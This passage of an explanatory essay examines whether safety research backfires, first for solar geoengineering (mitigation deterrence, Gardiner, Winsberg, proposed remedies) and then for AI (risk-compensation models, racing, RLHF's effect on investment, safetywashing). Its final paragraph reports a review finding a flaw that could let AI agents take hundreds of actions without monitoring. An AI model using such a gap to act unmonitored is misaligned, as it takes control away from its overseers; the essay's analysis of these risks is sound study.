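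A government that funds research and also sets climate targets is in a similar position to the professor. Its best option is to fund the research and keep its targets, its second best is to keep its targets without funding the research, and its worst is to fund the research and then weaken its targets. If the government would weaken its targets if it funded the research, actualists would tell it not to fund the research, while possibilists would tell it to fund the research and keep its targets.

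Actualism seems to let the government use its own weakness as an excuse, while possibilism implies that the government should take a step that will lead to the worst result.

In practice, nobody knows for certain what the government would do. *Probabilism* proposes a third position for cases where the future is still open. One natural approach is to weigh each outcome by its probability. Suppose funding the research is worth 10 if the government keeps its targets and 0 if it doesn't, while not funding it is worth 6. The government should then fund the research only if it is more than 60% likely to keep its targets after doing so.

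A university researcher is in a different position because somebody else sets the targets. Possibilists set aside the bad choices that a person could avoid making, but the researcher cannot make the government's choices. Under both possibilism and actualism, the researcher therefore has to consider what ministers would do, including any predicted deterrence.

A better reason to discount deterrence is that politicians act freely and are responsible for what they do. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained that the law usually treats another person's free, deliberate and informed act as breaking the causal chain. On this view, if a minister cites a study to justify a weaker target, the minister is responsible for that target rather than the scientist who wrote the study.

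A person sometimes shares responsibility for harm that someone else later chooses to cause. In the 1948 English case *Stansbie v Troman*, a decorator left a house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and a thief stole the owner's jewellery. The court held the decorator liable because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out. It is harder to show that scientists have a duty to guard against bad climate policy. The argument for holding them responsible is strongest when they exaggerate their results, since people who rely on false claims are not making an informed choice.

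Even if politicians are entirely to blame for the extra warming, it still harms people, so a funder who cares about consequences has to count that harm. Supporters of research also rely on predictions that others will act badly. Morrow and Svoboda, in *Geoengineering and Non-Ideal Theory*, point out that the strongest arguments for geoengineering assume that people only partly do what justice requires. Someone who supports research because governments are failing to cut emissions cannot consistently ignore how those governments might respond to the research.

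### Gardiner's objections to "arming the future"

Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, criticised an argument for research made by Crutzen and others. They argued that if emissions cuts fail, people later this century may have to choose between catastrophic warming and geoengineering. In their view, geoengineering would be the lesser evil, but people could choose it only if research began soon.

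Gardiner, a philosopher, objected that this argument assumes that research does not affect the probability of the emergency. If research weakens mitigation, it could help cause the emergency it is meant to prepare for, making the prediction a "self-fulfilling prophecy". The strength of this objection depends on how much research raises the probability of an emergency compared with how much it reduces the harm. If research halves the harm, for example, it is worth doing unless it at least doubles the probability.

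He also argued that there are other ways to help future people, such as developing very cheap clean energy, stockpiling solar panels for rapid use or setting up an international programme for climate refugees. The emergency would result from the present generation's failure, so he thought this generation might owe its successors a large compensation fund as well as research. It might even have to take greater risks itself for their sake.

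Gardiner compared the argument for research to a family's reasons for taking its children out of school to train them for combat, in case climate change destroys society. Fighting might be better than starving, he argued, but planning for it now looks like a way of avoiding responsibility. He feared "moral corruption", in which wealthy emitters accept weak arguments because they are convenient.

These objections show that research is not enough, but they don't show that it is wrong. People who put others in danger may owe them compensation and a means of escape. Research on solar geoengineering also costs too little to prevent governments from buying solar panels or helping refugees. Gardiner's suspicion of convenient arguments is a good reason to examine them closely, but a convenient argument can still be correct. He claimed only that the case for research was not straightforward or decisive.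 Freiman (2022) replied to him in *Picking Our Poison* with a conditional defence of geoengineering.

### When learning something can do harm

The philosopher Eric Winsberg defended public research by asking how new information could make things worse. *A modest defense of scientific research into geoengineering strategies* (Winsberg 2020), a draft of a paper he published in 2021, began with the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that, under ordinary conditions, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, because the person deciding can always ignore it.

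Winsberg identified two exceptions, which he called "unGoodian" costs. Doing the research may send a signal that changes other people's behaviour, as the moral hazard objection predicts. The people who act on the findings may also misinterpret them. He took his example of misinterpretation from Philip Kitcher, who opposed research into biological explanations of social inequality. Kitcher feared that a prejudiced society would readily accept evidence for such explanations and largely ignore evidence against them.

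A similar bias could make research on aerosols harmful. Suppose encouraging and discouraging results are equally likely. Encouraging results lead governments to relax their climate policies, which does 4 units of harm, while discouraging results lead them to tighten those policies, which brings 1 unit of benefit. Better decisions about spraying add 1 unit of benefit in either case. The expected value of the research is then −0.5. If discouraging results led to policy changes that brought 4 units of benefit instead, the expected value would be +1.

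Winsberg could think of no reason to expect such an uneven response to aerosol research. McLaren's account of politicians looking for excuses provides one, since they would use the encouraging results and ignore the rest. However, there is little evidence so far that this excuse has changed policy.

Winsberg was more worried about biased research and about a country deciding to spray aerosols on its own. As an example of bias, he cited studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. About 90% of the government-funded studies found significant toxic effects, while none of the industry-funded ones did. He thought public funding would encourage shared standards for aerosol research, as it has among climate modellers who run the same simulations and compare results. This argument has become more relevant since a single start-up raised more than a quarter of all funding for solar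 geoengineering.

Winsberg also expected joint research to help countries agree on rules, as American and Soviet work on detecting earthquakes helped with treaties on nuclear tests. The philosopher Megan Blomfield had argued the opposite, that countries would agree more easily before research showed which of them would gain from spraying. Winsberg replied that some countries, such as rich Gulf states that fear rising seas, can already guess that they would probably gain. He thought the evidence that research builds international norms was weaker than the evidence that it reduces bias.

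Gardiner warned that large projects tend to continue once they have created institutions with an interest in them. Winsberg answered that drug companies abandon most of the treatments they investigate, and that Brazil and South Africa gave up on nuclear weapons after spending heavily on research.

His treatment of moral hazard is less convincing. He thought the effect of research on mitigation was largely irrelevant because dangerous warming was coming anyway. But an extra 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.1°C whether the world is heading for 1.5°C or 3°C, and that 0.1°C probably does more harm in the hotter world.

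### Should governments keep people from knowing?

Restricting research for fear of the public's reaction treats citizens as unfit to decide for themselves. In 1972 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that a state may not restrict speech merely because it might persuade people that a harmful act is worth doing. He thought autonomous people must be free to weigh reasons for themselves. On this view, a government could not justify suppressing a climate model's results on the grounds that voters might find them reassuring.

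Scanlon later decided that his principle was too rigid. The principle also protects speech, so it does not require governments to fund research or allow outdoor experiments. Many of the people whom mitigation deterrence would harm live in other countries or have not been born, so they have no say in how today's voters respond.

Citizens can also decide to limit research themselves. A parliament that does so after open debate does not treat voters as incompetent, whereas officials who quietly withhold information do. Officials may also be wrong about the public, as the policymakers were in Andrews, Delton and Kline's laboratory game.

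### The bird flu papers

Governments have restricted research because they feared how other people might use it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board feared that someone might use the methods to cause a pandemic and asked the journals to leave out the details. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions of the two papers, and the journals published both that year.

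In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such proposals.

Deliberate misuse of the bird flu research would have required only a few people. If 10,000 people could follow a published method and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it to do harm, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one would. A single attack could be catastrophic. But if one person in 100,000 puts less effort into cutting emissions, the effect on the climate is negligible. Serious harm would require many people, or a few powerful ones, to reduce their efforts.

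The restrictions that suit bird flu research would therefore do little to prevent mitigation deterrence. An attacker needs the method, which editors can remove and governments can restrict. But simply hearing that a fallback may exist can be enough to make someone relax about emissions, and that possibility is already public knowledge. An attack would also be a crime, whereas voters and legislators are entitled to choose weaker climate policies, even if the choice is wrong. And the pause was partly meant to prevent dangerous viruses from escaping, a risk that computer models of aerosols don't pose.

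### Official calls for prohibition

Official calls for prohibition mostly concern deployment or outdoor experiments. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, called on governments to prevent geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. The decision exempted small, controlled studies, and most legal scholars consider it non-binding.

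Environmental groups cited the decision in 2011 when they opposed a British test of equipment for spraying particles. According to Winsberg, they also argued that the test would weaken Britain's position in climate negotiations. The organisers postponed the test and later cancelled it, partly because of a dispute over patents.

Mexico's government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, after the company Make Sunsets released balloons there. Later that year, African environment ministers called for an international non-use agreement. The Council of the European Union wants a moratorium on deployment only. The American state bans also cover outdoor experiments, but they were motivated more by belief in chemtrails than by concern for mitigation.

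None of these measures would stop modellers from publishing encouraging results or journalists from reporting them. A ban on outdoor experiments could reduce mitigation deterrence if the experiments made solar geoengineering look closer to use than it is. It could also leave the modellers' claims untested. Bodansky and Parker thought a ban on ocean iron fertilisation trials would have had that effect.

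### Remedies short of a ban

Governments could let research continue while making it harder for anyone to use the research as a reason to emit more. In Issues in Science and Technology, Bodansky and Parker accepted that the government of a high-emitting country might relax its efforts to cut emissions, and supported further work on policies that tie solar geoengineering to those cuts.

| Remedy | How it might limit deterrence | Main difficulty |
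|---|---|---|
| Fund research only while the government meets its emissions commitments | The government loses its research programme if it relaxes its efforts | The research budget is too small to be much of an incentive |
| Let a state claim a right to spray only if it has met its own emissions goals and the rest of the world has not | The fallback depends on mitigation | A desperate state might spray anyway |
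| Forbid governments to count cooling towards emissions targets | Aerosols cannot make up for missed cuts | Governments could still loosen the targets |
| Study governance and security before environmental effects | There is less good news about the technology to encourage complacency | Decisions about governance depend on knowing the effects |
| Require independent review of experiments | Reviewers can stop weak projects and correct exaggerated claims | Reviewers can judge physical risks more easily than political ones |

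If Britain made ARIA's £56.8 million in research funding conditional on meeting its emissions targets, the threat of losing it would hardly deter a minister who could save billions of pounds by missing a target. The condition would also stop the research when mitigation was failing, which is when its supporters think governments would need it most.

Governments would have a stronger incentive to cut emissions if the right to deploy solar geoengineering depended on those cuts and they valued that right. But other countries would have to believe that a state that missed its emissions goals would not deploy, which would be hard to believe if that state were suffering deadly heat.

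Independent review may be easier to introduce. In *Could lessons from medical research ethics inform better conversations and governance*, Fitzgerald, Van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2026) looked at how medicine has handled controversial research and suggested an oversight mechanism, defined boundaries and a specialised review system. Reviewers could, for example, require researchers to explain that aerosols would not remove carbon dioxide, but they could not control how politicians used the results.

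A rule against counting cooling towards emissions targets is probably the most practical of these remedies, because it would take little to adopt and do no harm if the feared deterrence never appeared. Governments could adopt it now, before any national target relies on aerosols or companies have a financial interest in the outcome.

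## Models in which AI safety research leads to riskier AI

Some AI researchers worry that making AI safer could have the same kind of side effect that critics expect from solar geoengineering research. If safety work makes a given AI system less dangerous, developers may respond by building or releasing more capable systems, which bring new dangers. This would be risk compensation, which Peltzman thought he had found among drivers.

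Let P be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, S the amount of safety work, and C a measure of how capable an AI system is and how widely its developer releases it. One more unit of safety work changes P in two ways:

change in P = (direct effect of S on P) + (effect of C on P) × (change in C that S causes)

The first term is positive. The second is negative if developers respond by raising C, and safety work backfires if the second term is larger in magnitude than the first.

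*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) distinguishes this from moral hazard, in which the harm falls on someone other than the decision-maker. AI could involve both, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the company that caused it.

### How the AI case differs from the climate case

Research on aerosols can weaken mitigation only by influencing voters, ministers or investors, because the scientists who do it do not run coal power stations. In AI, the companies that build the most capable systems also do much of the safety research, so they can act on the results before anyone else hears of them.

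AI safety research also shares methods with research that makes AI more capable. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) discusses work on alignment, meaning how far an AI system acts as its developer intended. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. RLHF can teach a system to refuse harmful requests, but it can also make the system better at summarising text. Research on aerosols for solar geoengineering does not improve coal technology in a comparable way.

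Alignment work can therefore speed up AI development even if developers' attitude to risk stays the same. A more useful system earns more money, which the company can spend on training the next one. Research that looks inside AI systems to detect deception may also suggest better designs. Guest and colleagues call this the "relative progress problem". They doubt that such accidental insights matter much, since so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

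AI safety research also brings benefits sooner than solar geoengineering research does, because developers can apply many safety techniques to systems already in use. In this respect, AI safety research is more like a seat belt.

### A laboratory choosing how far to go

The economist Philip Trammell built a simple model of risk compensation that leaves out these other effects. In it, people outside an AI laboratory first do an amount of safety work, S, and the laboratory then chooses C. This order allows the most risk compensation. If the laboratory chose C first and could not change it, extra safety work would make everyone safer. Trammell thinks reality is somewhere between these two cases, because people respond to one another's work after a delay.

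The laboratory values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is how much better life without the AI is than a catastrophe. The probability of survival is exp(−C/S), so doubling the safety work lets the laboratory double capability at the same risk. It chooses C to maximise:

expected value = (C + k) × exp(−C/S)

A small increase in C raises the value of survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of survival by a proportion 1/S. The laboratory should keep raising C until the two are equal, which happens when:

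C = S − k

If S is less than k, the best choice is C = 0, meaning the most capable AI that carries no risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, putting S − k into the survival formula gives:

probability of survival = exp(k/S − 1)

The table shows the results when k is 1. The last two columns add a limit of 3 on C, beyond which the laboratory has nothing to gain.

| Safety work (S) | C, no limit | Survival, no limit | C, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
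|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

Without the limit, every increase in safety work makes survival less likely. For example, if the laboratory kept C at 1, raising S from 2 to 4 would increase the probability of survival from 0.61 to 0.78. But the laboratory responds by raising C to 3, and the probability falls to 0.47.

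If k is 0, the laboratory considers going without the AI as bad as a catastrophe. It then accepts the same risk however much safety work is done, and the probability of survival stays at 0.37. Safety work makes survival more likely only if k is negative, meaning the laboratory would rather face a catastrophe than go without the AI.

Trammell explains the result by comparing it to shopping. If carrots become cheaper, a shopper will probably buy more of them, and may buy fewer potatoes if the two are good substitutes. Similarly, safety work reduces the risk of adding capability, so the laboratory chooses more capability and, when k is positive, accepts a lower chance of survival.

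The laboratory is choosing well by its own standards, because its expected value rises from 1 to 1.21 to 1.89 as safety work increases from 1 to 2 to 4. This is the same rational substitution as in the single-planner climate models. The laboratory's substitution harms other people if they care more about avoiding a catastrophe than it does.

The laboratory may also overestimate what the safety work has achieved. If it believes S is twice its true value, it sets C at 2S − k. With k at 1 and S at 4, it sets C at 7 instead of 3, and the true chance of survival is 0.17 instead of 0.47. McLaren similarly worries that people will overestimate how well aerosols can substitute for emissions cuts. In Trammell's model, however, safety work can backfire even when everybody judges the risks correctly.

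### Two conditions for a backfire

Trammell expects safety work to do more harm than good only if life without the AI is better than a catastrophe (so that k is positive) and fear of a catastrophe keeps the laboratory's AI far less capable than the laboratory would otherwise choose.

As the table shows, the second condition matters because once C reaches its limit of 3, the laboratory has no reason to raise it further, and more safety work makes survival more likely. The relationship between safety work and survival is U-shaped, as it was for flying. Hardly anyone would board an aircraft as unreliable as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, so the earliest safety improvements probably led to more deaths by making people willing to fly. Once flying was common, further improvements saved lives, because passengers gain little from reckless flying except slightly cheaper tickets.

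Heroin use, for example, is still far below its limit. Heroin kills fewer people than alcohol, partly because its dangers put most people off. Trammell suspects that if heroin became as safe as alcohol, more people would use it than now drink, and it would eventually kill more people than alcohol does.

One reader replied that the second condition may not hold for AI. If developers are already going as fast as they can, they have no restraint to relax, so safety work is simply good. Trammell agreed that safety concerns were not slowing developers much when he wrote. He expected this to change once AI offered enormous benefits along with a serious risk of disaster. If developers delayed a system because of its dangers, that would be evidence of the change, and risk compensation would then matter more.

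The same reader pointed out that much technical safety work helps people learn how dangerous AI is, which can keep the most optimistic developer from pressing ahead while others hold back. For example, a bad result on a test for dangerous capabilities gives a developer a reason to stop. Aerosol research that finds serious side effects can discourage people in the same way.

Another reader doubted that laboratories and safety researchers want very different things. Many people in both groups think advanced AI could bring huge benefits and would accept some risk to get it, so they may disagree mainly about how large the risk is. Trammell accepted that they could disagree more about the size of the risk than about goals, but noted that risk compensation would remain, because a laboratory that underestimates every risk by the same proportion will still raise C when safety improves.

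The exact figures depend on the formula for survival. Trammell also tried 1 − C²/S and found that when k is 0, the laboratory again keeps survival constant, this time at two thirds. He did not estimate how strong the effect is for AI, and offered the model as a way to think about particular cases.

On this reasoning, some kinds of safety work are less likely to backfire than others. Making a system safer when its developer was going to release it anyway is better than making a much more powerful system just safe enough to release. Safety work also does more good if developers need a long time to respond to it. A regulator could combine safety work with a cap on capability, so that developers could not offset the added safety by building more capable systems.

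### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues describe a related problem in which a developer decides whether to release a system. If the system is very unsafe, even a selfish developer will withhold it, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If it is very safe, releasing it is good for nearly everyone. A system between these extremes can fall in a "dangerous valley", where it is safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for society as a whole.

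Suppose a successful release is worth 1 to the developer and a catastrophe would cost it 4. With p as the probability of a catastrophe, the developer gains on average if:

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 4

This is true whenever p is below 20%. If society gains 2 from a successful release and loses 98 from a catastrophe, a release benefits society on average only when p is below 2%, so the valley runs from 2% to 20%.

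Safety work therefore does harm only when it lowers p enough for the developer to release the system but not enough to cross the valley. Lowering p from 30% to 10% creates a 10% risk of catastrophe where there was none, because the developer would not have released the system at 30%. Lowering it from 30% to 1% takes the system across the valley. Lowering it from 15% to 10% is also good, since the developer would have released the system at 15% anyway.

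In Trammell's model too, raising S can make the outcome worse for everyone but the laboratory before making it better. Suppose that k is 1 for the laboratory and 5 for everyone else, and that C cannot exceed 3. When S is 1, the laboratory takes no risk, and the outcome is worth 5 to everyone else. When S is 4, the outcome is worth only about 3.8 to them, and it exceeds 5 only once S passes about 6.4.

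The valley also exists for earlier decisions, such as whether to start or continue training a system that could be dangerous even before its release. It can also arise from the decisions of regulators, or of members of the public who pressure companies, if they too drop their objections once a system seems safe enough.

Guest and colleagues recommend measures that bring the developer's decision closer to society's interest. A regulator could require a licence for risky systems. Companies could agree to share profits above some very high level, which would make a gamble less attractive. Tight security would stop thieves from copying a dangerous system and releasing it. Nobody has proposed similar licences for easing off on emissions cuts, but a legally binding emissions target partly serves the same purpose.

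*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that makes general-purpose AI, and specialist firms that adapt it. In the model, a weak safety standard can backfire, but suitable standards for both the AI company and the specialists can improve both safety and performance, because each side can then rely on the other to do its part.

Guest and colleagues rank the dangerous valley third among four problems, ordered roughly by how much harm they expect. The relative progress problem is first. The second is a false sense of security, where people wrongly assume that a technique that works on today's systems will work on more capable ones. The fourth is that a well-aligned system could serve a malicious owner better. They still consider alignment work extremely valuable and think that governments and funders can manage all four problems well enough.

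### States racing for a risky technology

Developers in competition must also consider that holding back may let a rival win. A preliminary paper by Stafford and colleagues models two states racing to deploy a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state's knowledge can rise through three levels, and at the third the technology is completely safe. In every period, each state decides whether to wait or deploy, and it can choose a less powerful version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would also hurt its rival.

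Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins the race, −e if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the states.

A single decision by one state, with invented numbers, shows the main effect. A cautious version of the technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing the race. A powerful version has a chance d of causing a disaster and only a 20% chance of losing. The state prefers the powerful version if:

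d + 0.2e < 0.05 + 0.5e

If e is 0.3, the state chooses the powerful version when d is below 14%. Safety research that lowers d from 20% to 10% makes the state switch to the powerful version, which doubles the chance of a disaster from 5% to 10%. If e is 0.6, the threshold is 23%, so the state would choose the powerful version even without the research, and the same research halves the chance of a disaster from 20% to 10%.

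The full model behaves similarly. In one example, one state starts ahead and enmity is 0.3. Both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold off, and above 20% both can be more cautious. Research that lowers the risk from just above 17% to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely over the whole race.

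Safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are already taking the greatest risks they can. But more enmity never lowers the overall risk in the model, and often raises it. Stafford and colleagues also assume that the states coordinate on the safest stable outcome, so real rivals could do worse.

The state that is behind can be the more dangerous one. If it hates losing and has a fair chance of winning with a less advanced technology, it may take risks, then become more careful if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern among people playing a game, where those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

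Participants in that experiment often chose the unsafe option even when their own risk was set to its highest level. If real developers behave like this, danger does little to restrain them, so safety work could not make them much less cautious. As in the student games about geoengineering, though, the players' losses were not comparable to those of a government or a company.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

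Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they have made a powerful weapon much safer, rather than slightly safer. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have avoided using for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade governments to use them while serious risks remain. The advice would be hard to follow, because researchers would need to know how close each government was to changing its mind. Withholding results would also leave people less safe if a government had already decided to use the weapons.

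### How a limit on risk changes the outcome

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race indefinitely only if the risk is low enough. Safety research that lowered the risk could therefore restart a race, although each step of that race would be less dangerous than before.

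The effect of safety research also depends on what a regulator limits. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk that each leading AI company may run in a month, for example at 1%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares such a ceiling with fixed development dates. More productive safety research lowers the risk if the dates are fixed, but under a ceiling it shortens the delay while the monthly risk stays at the limit.

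The ceiling builds risk compensation into the policy, but total risk could still fall. At 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 30% over 36 months of development and 21% over 24. Safety research that shortened development by a year would therefore make people safer, provided the danger ended when development did.

### What cheaper computing power does to safety

Governments and cloud companies can also influence safety through the price of computing power, which AI developers use for both safety and performance. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled developers who buy computing power, divide it between safety and performance, and compete for a prize. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win, but may also make its system harder to keep safe.

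In their model, p is performance and s is safety, measured as the odds against that developer causing a disaster. X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute spent on each:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the spending is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by m, safety changes by a factor of:

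m^(α − θβ)

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the chance of safety starts at 90% (odds of 9 to 1 against a disaster). Quadrupling the compute for both purposes lowers the chance of safety to about 86% if θ is 1.5, but raises it to about 93% if θ is 0.5.

Jensen and colleagues found that when developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Giving a developer compute for safety could also make a disaster more likely if the developer is free to move its own compute to performance.

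In the model, subsidising the most careful developer improves safety if the subsidy is so large that rivals can no longer compete, because the winner can then spend heavily on safety. A moderate subsidy can reduce safety, because it puts a less careful rival behind and gives that rival a reason to cut corners. If developers differ in how much they fear a disaster, subsidising the one that fears it less is often better for safety.

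The result about careful developers also depends on who can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, it is better to help a developer who thinks safety is difficult than one who thinks it is very easy, provided their beliefs are far enough apart. This does not generally hold if every competitor can cause a disaster.

Jensen and colleagues got these results by solving the model on a computer for many sets of parameter values, and did not prove them mathematically. The values of α, β and θ for real AI systems are uncertain, particularly for the kinds of safety that would prevent a catastrophe. The model is more useful for showing that a well-meant subsidy could backfire than for predicting whether a particular one would.

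### The doomed rock climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make a more sweeping argument in *AI Safety*. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would improve her grip and help her climb higher but would not stop her from eventually falling, so giving it to her would turn a broken bone into a fatal accident.

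Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. By "failure" they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures mean that AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

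If all four are true, people should not provide the safety measures. In this argument, safety measures do harm simply by postponing the first failure while AI keeps getting more powerful. Unlike Trammell's model, the argument does not require a developer to weigh risk against reward.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. People who favour mitigation, which here means limiting the damage from a failure, reject the second. Holists argue that the total effect of AI matters, including its benefits and any later failures, rather than the first failure.

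They answer the optimists in three ways. Safety depends on fallible people, rules and equipment, which limits how reliable it can be. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage without any. And if people use AI to improve safety, its abilities to protect and to harm may stay roughly equal on average, but once both are large, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

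They think the same difficulties limit mitigation, except when a measure both prevents falls and softens them. Handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, for example, because the climber could grab one on the way down. Many AI safety measures could also do both. A reliable way to shut down a misbehaving system would make a failure less likely and less harmful, even if it also encouraged developers to build more powerful systems.

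The argument is weakest where it treats the size of the first failure as a guide to the total harm. Suppose that without safety work, a small accident does 1 unit of damage, and a large one that does 10 units follows with probability q. With safety work, the small accident never happens and the large one happens with probability r. The expected damage is 1 + 10q without safety work and 10r with it, so safety work is worse only if:

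r > q + 0.1

The first premise makes r equal to 1. Safety work is then harmful if the small accident would have had more than a 10% chance of preventing the large one, perhaps by frightening governments into strict rules. But if safety work can also prevent the large accident, the result depends on whether it does so more effectively than the small accident would. Cappelen and colleagues recognise that an early disaster could lead people to prevent a later one and that this makes the calculation delicate, but they do not estimate either probability.

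Readers raised two further objections in an online discussion, *ai safety a climb to armageddon*. One was that the main safety measure many people want is a pause in AI development, which would stop AI from becoming more powerful. The other was that developers are rushing ahead even though they lack promising alignment methods. If that is right, withholding safety research would not keep AI from becoming more powerful, and the third premise would fail for much of that research.

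## Do AI developers take more risk when safety improves?

No study has measured whether AI safety research makes developers take more risk overall, and the formal models allow either answer. People who think the research backfires usually make one of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Some say that safety methods make AI products more usable and so attract investment. Others say that safety work shields developers from public criticism. Still others say that developers respond to gains in safety by building more capable systems, which is risk compensation in the strict sense.

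### Did training on human feedback speed up AI?

The longest argument about the first claim concerns RLHF, which trains a system on people's ratings. Researchers worried about AI safety did much of the early work on it at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. They saw RLHF as a first step towards controlling systems whose work people cannot easily judge.

The method also made better products. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and rivals hurried to compete with it.

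Paul Christiano, who had led some of OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended that work in January 2023. He thought safety researchers accounted for little of the progress in AI because there were few of them and they were not very interested in speed. He also thought other developers would have adopted RLHF eventually, and could have got nearly the same results by training systems to imitate good answers. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

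One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could use it and because people had underestimated language models. He thought the surprise would have come anyway, probably with GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 about 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so if he was right, RLHF brought the rush of investment forward by a few months at most.

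The result from Ouyang and colleagues does not settle the matter, because their models learned by imitation first and from ratings afterwards.

Christiano also argued that withholding the method would have done little good, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly, leaving less time to study dangerous systems before they became common. He compared withholding it to opposing a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and unpopular. His argument is weaker if governments would have used the few extra months to prepare.

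Feedback training probably sped up investment, though by how much is disputed. This was a side effect of a useful method, and it would have happened even if no developer had become more willing to take risks. Not all safety work has this effect. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), new monitoring and isolation measures add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of OpenAI's training. Such measures raise a developer's costs and do little to make its products more attractive.

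### Safety work as public cover

In an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists were colleagues and went to the same parties. AI safety worked like this, he wrote, because two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies making AI more capable. He set out the argument that people who feared AI should learn from environmentalists by treating the companies with some hostility and pressing for regulation.

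Alexander also wrote that the companies would probably answer that building AI and making it safe go together, like building aircraft and preventing crashes. If engineers can make AI safe by improving it, the comparison with aircraft is better than the one with oil, because an oil company cannot make burning oil harmless to the climate by refining it better. But aircraft designers learned from crashes, and many people who fear AI think its first serious failure could be too large to learn from.

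Critics call it "safetywashing" when a company uses safety work to make its products look safer than they are. The term is modelled on "greenwashing". Suppose a piece of safety work lowers risk by A, people think it has lowered risk by B, and they relax enough to add back a fraction r of the reduction they believe in. Then:

net reduction in risk = A − rB

If r is one half, the work does harm when people think it is more than twice as effective as it is. Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability. A company can therefore report progress on safety merely by building a more capable model, which is one way people could come to overestimate how effective the work is.

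A company can benefit from looking careful. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, jumped when it announced a delay on safety grounds in November 2026. The company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates at the time. However, one rise in the share price is weak evidence of a motive, and a company that wanted only to look careful would choose something cheaper than delaying its main product.

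In the essay announcing the delay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A company using safety work to keep regulators away would be unlikely to ask for regulation. This is not conclusive either, since a leading company may find such rules easier to meet than its smaller rivals do.

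Outsiders can rarely check what companies say about their safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety. They found a flaw that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

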